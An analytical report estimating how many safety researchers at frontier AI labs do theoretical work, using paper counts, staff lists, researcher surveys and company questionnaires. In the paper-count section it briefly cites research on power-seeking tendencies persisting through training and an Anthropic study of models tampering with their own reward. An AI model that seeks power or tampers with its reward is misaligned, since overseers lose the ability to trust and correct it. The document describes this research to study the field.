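The two biases probably apply to different people. A mathematician who proves a theorem about AI safety has good reason to publish it, and a lab has little reason to object, so public lists should include nearly everyone who does formal work full-time. They are likely to miss conceptual researchers more often. So a list of names is better evidence for the small number of mathematicians at the labs than for the number of people who write plans and threat models.

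Some errors don't fit the formula because they add people who shouldn't be counted. Rice's rule of adding everyone at an AGI company lowers the share by inflating the denominator. Counting former employees can raise or lower the share. If a compiler forgot that Christiano and Irving had left OpenAI and added them to McAleese's 15, theorists would seem to make up 2 of 17 people, or 12%, even if the company had none left.

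Missing staff can also make the estimated share too high or too low. If a compiler finds 30 of the 40 people on a safety team and identifies three as theorists, the estimate is 10%. The true share would be 7.5% if the missing ten are all engineers, but 15% if three of them are theorists who write internal threat models. The compiler could narrow that range by asking the lab about the missing ten, which is far less work than compiling the list again.

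## Counting papers instead of people

A lab's papers are public even when its staff list isn't, and an abstract usually makes clear whether the work is a proof, a conceptual argument or an experiment. Counting papers therefore avoids much of the guesswork in a headcount, but converting a share of papers into a share of staff requires its own assumptions.

### Eighty papers from three labs

The most useful count for this purpose is in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). The three worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and wanted to help funders avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They collected technical papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or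 accidents.

Delaney and colleagues counted a paper only if it appeared on a lab's own website or its first author gave the lab as an affiliation. They went through the websites by hand and searched a preprint server for safety terms in titles. They accepted each lab's own idea of what a paper is, which made the counts inconsistent across labs. Anthropic's short interpretability updates counted because its website called them papers, while similar blog posts from Google DeepMind were not counted.

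The first version of the study missed relevant papers because of a bug in its code. Its abstract, still on the IAPS website, gives 61 papers in eight categories, while the corrected version has 80 in nine. Delaney and colleagues put each paper in the single category that fitted best, mostly based on its title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices.

| Category | Papers | Share |
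|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual inputs) | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | 1% |
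| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | 0% |

"Safety by design" is the category for agent foundations and for attempts to build AI systems with formal guarantees. Its 3% doesn't measure the labs' theory share, because the categories mostly describe the problem a paper addresses, and researchers can work on most of these problems with proofs or arguments as well as experiments.

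### Sorting the papers by method

Delaney and colleagues list all 80 papers in a spreadsheet. A recount of only the papers they cite in their text, plus one paper on debate, gives a minimum for how many are mainly conceptual or formal.

Both papers on safety by design count as formal work. One is *Discovering Agents* (2022), in which Zachary Kenton and colleagues propose a formal definition of an agent in terms of cause and effect. The other is probably a 2022 paper by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt on training agents to respect specific constraints instead of pursuing a goal by any available means.

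The text cites three lab papers on power-seeking, presumably the three in that category. In one, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of Google DeepMind show mathematically that power-seeking tendencies can persist through training. In another, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and two co-authors review whether older philosophical arguments about power-seeking apply to deep learning, which makes it a conceptual paper. Only the third, an Anthropic study of models that tamper with their own reward, is an experiment.

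Three more papers come from categories that sound empirical:

- Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind published a theoretical paper on debate in 2023, a forerunner of prover-estimator debate. They proved that an honest debater can win with a modest amount of computation, even if a dishonest opponent can use far more. The paper meets the inclusion rules, so it is probably among the 31 on human feedback.
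- Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues (2023) set out which dangerous capabilities and tendencies developers should test for. This is conceptual work, although a strict count might class part of it as policy.
- Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can regain "unlearned" knowledge from text in its prompt, so developers will still need to filter content. It is one of the two papers on unlearning.

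A 2023 paper by Farquhar and colleagues on detecting knowledge in language models combines proofs with experiments. Delaney and colleagues discuss it under honest AI, but it could reasonably count as either formal or empirical work.

| What counts as theory | Papers | Share of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| The safety by design category | 2 | 2.5% |
| Formal papers in any category | 4 | 5% |
| Formal and conceptual papers | 7 | 9% |
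| The same, plus the mixed paper | 8 | 10% |

The narrow share is therefore about 5% and the broad share about 10%. The broad share is more likely to be too low than too high. About half of the 11 papers in the five smallest non-empty categories are theoretical. Only two of the 69 papers in the four largest categories count as theoretical in the recount, and there are probably others. Three more would raise the broad share to 14%.

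The search rules could make the share too high or too low. In the comments on *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a LessWrong post about the study, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team said the study missed about half of that team's output from the period. At least 12 of the 19 interpretability papers are Anthropic's, so Google DeepMind has at most seven, and adding another seven would only lower the broad share from 10% to 9%. The rule about first authors could make the share too low, because it leaves out papers led by outside collaborators unless a lab put them on its website. Such collaborators did much of the work on causal alignment, Google DeepMind's most theoretical research area.

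Researchers at Google DeepMind led seven of the eight papers, and Ngo, at OpenAI, led the other. Nobody at Anthropic led any, though Shevlane's paper had co-authors at Anthropic and OpenAI. This fits Farquhar and Shah's belief that conceptual arguments influence their team more than the other labs' safety teams. But Google DeepMind has long published like an academic institute, while Anthropic publishes much of its thinking in blog posts, which this count excludes. Anthropic's count of zero is better evidence that it published few theorems than that nobody there did conceptual work.

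The eight papers are too few to show a trend. Three date from 2022, four from 2023 and one from the first seven months of 2024. The count ends well before the change of direction at Google DeepMind that Shah and Farquhar described in 2026.

### Why the labs might leave theory to others

Delaney and colleagues also asked which kinds of safety research a company has commercial reasons to do. They considered three reasons: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products.

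AI companies have little incentive to work on safety by design. The public pays little attention to speculative, long-term research, and a regulator can't easily require a company to make a conceptual breakthrough. The work is also unlikely to improve current products, and a system with provable safety might at first be less capable than its competitors. Delaney and colleagues therefore named safety by design as one of three areas that may progress slowly without outside support, along with multi-agent safety and model organisms. The UK government was already supporting part of this work, having committed £59 million to a programme on AI with formal guarantees.

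The same reasoning applies to theoretical work within the larger categories. Delaney and colleagues expected the labs to do plenty of research on human feedback, but less on speculative methods such as debate. They expected most of it to be on methods close to ordinary reinforcement learning, because the benefits come sooner. They also thought most AI companies would find research on eliciting a model's hidden knowledge less attractive because much of it was "very theoretical".

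The argument leaves out what the researchers want to do. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that all three labs were founded partly to reduce the risks of AI, but didn't try to predict how such values would affect the choice of projects. They suggested that Anthropic's values and history might explain its many interpretability papers better than commercial incentives do. A handful of committed theorists could make a similar difference to a lab's theory share, because the numbers are so small.

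A commenter on the LessWrong post asked why control wasn't on the list of neglected areas, since the labs had published no papers on it and seemed to have little commercial reason to start. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that the labs would take it up if outside researchers showed that it was promising. By 2026 control was part of one of Google DeepMind's seven research areas, so a lab soon took it up despite weak incentives in 2024. But the prediction of continued neglect is more plausible for agent foundations than it would have been for control, because control gives a lab something to install around its own AI agents and a new definition of agency doesn't.

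### Counts with no category for theory

Other people have counted safety papers over longer periods or across more organisations, but none of their categories isolates theoretical work.

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) is the best source for the years before 2021. (TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change society profoundly.) It covers the output of 17 organisations, including DeepMind and OpenAI. It lists about 360 formal publications by those organisations from 2016 to 2020, and about 570 other items, which it covers less completely. Riedel and Deibel divided the work into technical safety and "meta" safety, which includes forecasting, governance and strategy. They put agent foundations and decision theory in the technical group along with experiments on robustness, so the split can't be used to calculate the share of theoretical work. They listed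 finer categories, including philosophy, among possible improvements.

Anyone could still sort the DeepMind and OpenAI entries by method to get the labs' theory share of papers for 2018 to 2020. The same count would be less reliable for the whole field, because MIRI, then the main home of agent foundations, had stopped publishing its research by default. Riedel and Deibel also dated each paper by its formal publication, so MIRI's only 2020 entries, apart from some blog posts, were papers that had first come out as preprints years earlier. Counting them would make work that was mostly finished long before look like work done in 2020.

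Riedel and Deibel also excluded papers that would probably exist even without concerns about transformative AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the post warned that this could favour organisations already known for safety. This criterion could also favour theory, since an agent foundations paper rarely has another obvious purpose, while a company might pay for a robustness experiment for other reasons.

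In 2022 Jan Kirchner and colleagues used an algorithm to group alignment papers and forum posts by the similarity of their text. One group covered the foundations of alignment, the closest any of these counts comes to a category for theory. But text similarity measures subject better than method. An experiment on debate uses much the same vocabulary as a proof about debate, so the algorithm would tend to group them together. The forum posts also came mostly from people outside the labs.

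Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compiled 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Five companies contributed to 383 of them, and six American universities to most of the rest. Strauss and colleagues had a language model put each paper in one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- interpretability and transparency
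- privacy and security
- ethics and bias
- multi-agent and agentic safety
- policy and governance
- risks after deployment

Theoretical papers could be in any of them. Many are probably missing, because Strauss and colleagues started from papers on generative AI. For Google DeepMind, they searched a large bibliographic database for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model" or "transformer", and they didn't use the Google DeepMind papers that Delaney and colleagues had found. The title and abstract of a paper that proves a theorem about agents in general might not contain any of those terms. Sorting the 1,178 papers by method would therefore probably underestimate the share of theory at Google DeepMind, which seems to publish the most theory of the labs.

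This paper's use of the term "theoretical research" could also mislead. Strauss and colleagues write that the big companies prioritize it, but they mean research on models in isolation rather than on products in use, so even a laboratory experiment on a language model counts as theoretical. They find that company research concentrates on alignment and testing, which if anything suggests that most of it is empirical.

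Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) is an automated count of the three labs' own publications. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, up to the end of 2025, then used a language model to classify each by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. This gives the share of each lab's publications that concern safety, but it doesn't distinguish between research methods, so it can't show whether a lab employs any theorists.

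Even as a measure of safety research, the count has serious gaps. Finke found a downward trend at Anthropic, but a commenter on the LessWrong version pointed out that he had missed the company's separate alignment blog. Another noted that the labs publish little of their work on improving frontier models, which makes safety look like a larger part of their research than it is. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which makes its safety share look smaller.

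Nobody seems to have repeated the breakdown by Delaney and colleagues for the period after July 2024. The closest follow-up is *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, which partly uses their data but is more selective and focuses on existential risk. Its compiler planned to have safety researchers score the papers but gave up because scorers would be hard to find. The compiler calls the spreadsheet "currently unreliable". The compiler also wanted to give small labs more credit for the same output, but found lab size too hard to measure.

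### From papers to people

Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, of whom five do theory. In a year, each theorist publishes two papers and the 95 experimenters publish one each. Theoretical papers are then 10 of the lab's 105, or about 10%, although theorists are only 5% of its safety researchers.

More generally, let $s$ be the theory share of staff, $p$ the theory share of papers, and $k$ the number of papers per theorist divided by the number per experimenter. Then

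$$p = \frac{ks}{ks + (1-s)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad s = \frac{p}{p + k(1-p)}$$

The table applies the second formula to the shares from the recount.

| Theory share of papers | Staff share if $k$ = ½ | $k$ = 1 | $k$ = 2 | $k$ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (formal papers only) | 10% | 5% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 10% (broad recount) | 18% | 10% | 5% | 2.7% |
| 14% (with three more papers) | 24% | 14% | 7% | 4% |

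No lab has published the figures needed to calculate $k$, but it is probably above 1 because theoretical papers have fewer authors. Krakovna and Kramár's paper on power-seeking has two authors, while some of Anthropic's experimental papers have dozens. Delaney and colleagues count each as one paper. If the eight theoretical papers had three authors each on average and the other 72 had ten, theorists would account for 10% of the papers but only 3% of the author credits. Counting author credits would exaggerate the difference, since many people on a long author list contributed only a little.

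Paper counts can miss theoretical work, because a theorist can spend two years on a proof that fails and have nothing to publish, whereas a failed experiment may still make a paper. The counts may also include theoretical papers by people outside the safety teams, which would inflate the estimate of how many safety staff do theory.

As a rough check, we can work out how many theorists it would take to write the papers. Eight papers in 31 months is about three a year across the three labs. McAleese estimated that those labs had 55 safety researchers in 2022 and 85 in 2025, so 70 is a reasonable figure for the period in between. If each theorist led one paper a year, the labs would need three theorists, or 4% of their safety researchers. If each led one every two years, they would need six, or 9%. Both figures leave out theorists whose work the labs didn't publish and part-time theory that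 never became a paper.

Counting papers also underrepresents safety engineers. Someone who maintains the software for a lab's tests may never be the first author of a paper, and the test results often go into the report on a new model rather than a research paper. A lab could hire twenty such engineers without publishing any more papers, which would lower the share of its staff who do theory but not the share of its papers that are theoretical.

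Unpublished applied research has a similar effect. Delaney and colleagues say a lab might keep safety research to itself because publishing it could help competitors or foreign governments, or because the staff may not want the trouble of writing it up. They think robustness research is especially likely to stay private because publishing it could show attackers which defences they have to beat.

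In the example of 100 researchers, suppose the lab withholds half of its experimental papers. Theory then makes up 10 of the 57.5 published papers, or 17%, although theorists are still 5% of the staff. If the lab also withheld half of its theoretical papers, theory's share would return to 10%. That could happen with threat models, which Kokotajlo's account of OpenAI suggests were hard to publish, but it is less likely with proofs.

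Withholding also makes trends in published papers hard to interpret. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the organisations they tracked published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was particularly steep at Google DeepMind, which may have held work back for competitive reasons. According to Finke, safety researchers he knows there say it has become harder to get resources or permission to publish. If the labs increasingly withhold applied work in particular, theory's share of their published papers would rise even if no one changed jobs. A fall in that share after 2023 would therefore be better evidence of a real change in staff than a rise.

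## Surveys of researchers and companies

Researchers know how they spend their own time, so the simplest way to measure the theory share would be to ask them. Surveys of the field have mostly covered other topics, such as how dangerous AI is, which research is promising and whom organisations want to hire. A few also recorded where respondents worked or what kind of work they did.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people working on long-term AI risk in 2021, and AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers in 2024. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, interviewed people at safety organisations about hiring in 2024 and again in late 2025.

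| Survey | Invited | Answered | Staff of frontier labs | Relevant question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | about 117 | 44 | some at OpenAI, none who named DeepMind | whether they had done a lot of technical safety research or strategy |
| AE Studio, 2024 | anyone in the field | about 125 | at least one each at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | which research directions are promising |
| MATS, 2024 | not published | 31 | some, number not published | which kinds of researcher they want to hire |
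| MATS, 2025 | not published | 23 | some, number not published | the same |

### Two surveys of opinion

Bensinger's *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (2021) invited readers to guess the answers before he published them. He had sent his questions directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI, the funder Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, passed them on to colleagues. The OpenAI contact posted them in a Slack channel with 85 members and told people to answer only if they worked on long-term AI topics, so the number of people invited at OpenAI is a guess.

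Respondents could name their employer and tick a box if they had done a lot of technical safety research. Fifteen people ticked the box and named MIRI, FHI, CHAI or OpenAI. At least one of them was at CHAI, so fewer than 15 were at OpenAI. An exact number still wouldn't give the share of OpenAI's safety researchers who did theory, because someone who proved theorems and someone who trained models would have ticked the same box. If we guessed that most of those at MIRI were theorists and most of those at OpenAI were experimenters, the estimate would come from what we already believed about the two employers.

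Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett got a better response to a survey on how an AI catastrophe might happen, with 75 replies from 135 invitations. Their survey doesn't help estimate the labs' staffing, though, because the organisations they list as invited are nonprofits, funders and university centres, and the published results aren't broken down by employer or type of work.

AE Studio posted its *survey for alignment researchers* publicly on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and promised to give $40 to an AI safety organisation for each researcher who took part. Nobody knows how many eligible people saw the post, so the response rate can't be calculated. Google DeepMind isn't among the 25 employers that AE Studio lists, although some respondents kept their employer private.

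The respondents rated research directions taken from Leech's 2023 review. They thought evaluations and interpretability were the most promising and were least excited about theoretical approaches, such as provably safe AI. AE Studio had no motive to make theory look unpopular, because it wants to work on neglected approaches itself. It warned readers not to conclude that everyone should drop theory for interpretability.

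Still, these are ratings of promise, and people don't always work on what they rate highly. A lab researcher might rate agent foundations highly but spend every day building tests because that is their assigned work.

One reader, who had started the survey and given up, doubted that the sample was typical. He expected that most people who finished it were junior and had time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% had funding and about 75% had done alignment work for more than a year. Its list of donations weakly supports the reader's view, since 63 of the 93 researchers whose choices it records gave their $40 to AI Safety Camp or MATS, which both train newcomers. But senior researchers may also think training is a good use of $40.

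### What non-response does to a small group

Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 safety researchers, of whom 50, or 5%, are theorists. If 60% of the theorists answer but only 20% of the others do, 30 theorists and 190 other people reply. Theorists then make up 14% of the replies, nearly three times their true share. If the response rates were reversed, theorists would make up 10 of 580 replies, or 1.7%.

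The organiser can't tell from the replies which of these has happened. The overall response rate is 22% in the first case and 58% in the second, but it would also be 22% if both groups responded at that rate.

Theorists may answer more often, because many of them read the forums where people post such surveys and they don't have an employer's communications department to worry about. A survey on AI risk will also attract too many conceptual researchers if the people who worry most about catastrophe are the keenest to answer questions about it. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a survey from 2012–2014 in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while people in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%.

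Small samples add another error. If 10% of a lab's safety staff are theorists and ten of the staff respond, there is a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that none of the ten is a theorist.

Pollsters correct for uneven response by weighting, which means counting each reply for more or less until every group has its real size. Suppose ten people at a lab reply, including one theorist, and so do ten people at a mathematical institute, including eight theorists. Theorists make up 9 of the 20 replies, or 45%. But if the lab has 200 safety researchers and the institute has 20, the lab's replies should count for ten times as much:

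$$\frac{200 \times 0.1 + 20 \times 0.8}{220} \approx 16\%$$

This is a big improvement if OpenAI has about 200 safety staff, as Olson counted, but McAleese counted 15. With 15 instead of 200, the same replies give a weighted share of 50%, which is higher than the unweighted share. An organiser who doesn't know which count to use can say only that the share is between 16% and 50%.

Bensinger's survey would be harder to weight because 17 of the 44 respondents didn't name an employer. He invited 17 people at MIRI, and five respondents said they worked there. MIRI's response rate could therefore be from 29%, if none of the 17 unidentified respondents worked there, to 100%, if 12 of them did. One reader of *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* tried to make a separate forecast for each organisation but found the affiliations too uncertain for the forecasts to mean much.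 Nobody named DeepMind as their employer, so it has no identified replies to weight.

Weighting by employer also doesn't correct for uneven response rates within a lab, even if the organiser knows the lab's exact size. In the example, one in ten of the lab's respondents is a theorist. If theorists there were three times as likely to respond as their colleagues, they would make up less than 4% of the lab's staff.

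### Whom the labs want to hire

The MATS interviews are more useful because they were with people who make or influence hiring decisions. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) sorts researchers into three types. Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory with current experiments. Iterators are experimenters who learn through quick trial and error. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most valuable as managers and communicators.

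Interviewees at frontier labs most wanted experienced Iterators. Their safety teams had a backlog of experiments to run and questions nobody had yet turned into experiments. Nearly every role also required very good software skills, because a weak programmer could get lost in a lab's enormous codebase.

Few organisations of any kind were looking for Connectors, though most would have made an exception for someone with a record of influential ideas. Small nonprofits had little use for them because they usually existed to pursue their founder's ideas. Academics were more interested. Many applicants to MATS and similar programmes wanted to be Connectors, so there were more candidates than jobs.

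Most Connectors can design and run experiments, according to yams and colleagues, who give Paul Christiano and Alex Turner as examples, so "Connector" shouldn't be read as "theorist". A mathematician who only proves theorems doesn't fit any of the three types well. If labs rarely want Connectors, they probably want pure mathematicians even less, but this is an inference.

At least one lab already employs a Connector, since Turner works at Google DeepMind.

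MATS repeated the interviews in the last quarter of 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders, and described the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Technical organisations still preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the routine work of running experiments. In a comment, someone from the project added that labs now want something closer to a mix of the two, or at least Iterators with extremely good judgement about what to work on.

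That might be the first sign of rising demand for conceptual work at the labs. But it is a forecast, and in 2024 the interviewees disagreed about future needs. In the 2025 round, Connectors are also defined much more demandingly than before, as people who create entirely new research paradigms. A lab could want one or two such people and still fill nearly all its vacancies with experimenters.

The second round also helps explain why job adverts give an incomplete picture of a lab's safety staff. According to MATS, labs treat safety research and putting it into products as separate jobs, and they mostly fill the product jobs with engineers they already employ, who may never have answered a safety advert.

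The number of interviewees who worked at labs is not reported for either round. The 2024 interviews were all anonymous, and the write-up summarizes a consensus without tallies, so "labs want Iterators" could be the view of three people or fifteen.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

A company can know the size of its own teams, so a survey of companies avoids most of the problems with sampling individuals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, surveys companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which outside experts grade AI companies on safety. By July 2025, the index included nine survey questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams.

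The question on teams in the two later editions asks each company to name its technical safety teams and describe their work, separating immediate product safety from longer-term research. It also asks for the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and engineers, with each person counted once, under their main team. The answers would give the total technical safety staff without double counting, but not the number who do conceptual or formal work, because the question has no category for it. The closest of its example safety topics is "risk-modeling".

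Five of the eight companies returned the survey for the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai. The Institute praised Anthropic and Google DeepMind for becoming more transparent by returning it, so presumably neither had done so for the July edition.

The latest edition listed on the Future of Life Institute's homepage in early December was its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Five of nine companies took part. Meta joined and xAI dropped out. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond either.

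Returning the survey is not the same as answering the question, however.

| Company | Answer on teams, December 2025 | Answer on teams, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | seven subteams and projects, no staff numbers | eight, no staff numbers |
| Anthropic | four areas "and more", no staff numbers | the same |
| Google DeepMind | apparently blank | apparently blank |
| Meta | did not take part | team names, no staff numbers |
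| xAI | apparently blank | did not take part |
| Z.ai | 20–30 FTEs | more than 10 FTEs |

None of the three main labs gave a number in either edition. The Index grades companies partly on whether they take part in the survey, which gives them a reason to return the form but less reason to answer every question. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including interpretability, alignment evaluations and preparedness, but none for theory. This is consistent with Arb Research's list of the company's teams. However, OpenAI wrote that its subteams and projects "include" these eight, so the list may be incomplete. A theorist could also work in one of the eight, perhaps on oversight and control.

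Z.ai, the only company to give numbers, reported fewer safety staff in 2026 than it had seven months earlier, possibly half as many or fewer. It probably counted different people. In 2025 it included its post-training team along with its evaluation and safety teams, while in 2026 it listed only a "Safety Center" that works on product safety. If a company's answers can change this much under the same instructions, a single figure from OpenAI or Anthropic would need to come with a list of the teams it includes.

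### What a useful survey would require

The Future of Life Institute could add a question to its form asking how many of the safety FTEs go to conceptual or formal work. Getting the labs to answer would be difficult, since they already leave out the total number of safety FTEs, which is easier to report.

A survey of a lab's own researchers could also work if nearly all of them replied. If 36 people on a team of 40 replied, the other four could change the theory share by at most 10 percentage points.

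No existing survey comes close to that coverage of any lab. The surveys are reasonable evidence of what safety researchers think about theory, how some of them describe their approach, and whom the labs want to hire. But they can't show how a lab divides its work among its current staff.
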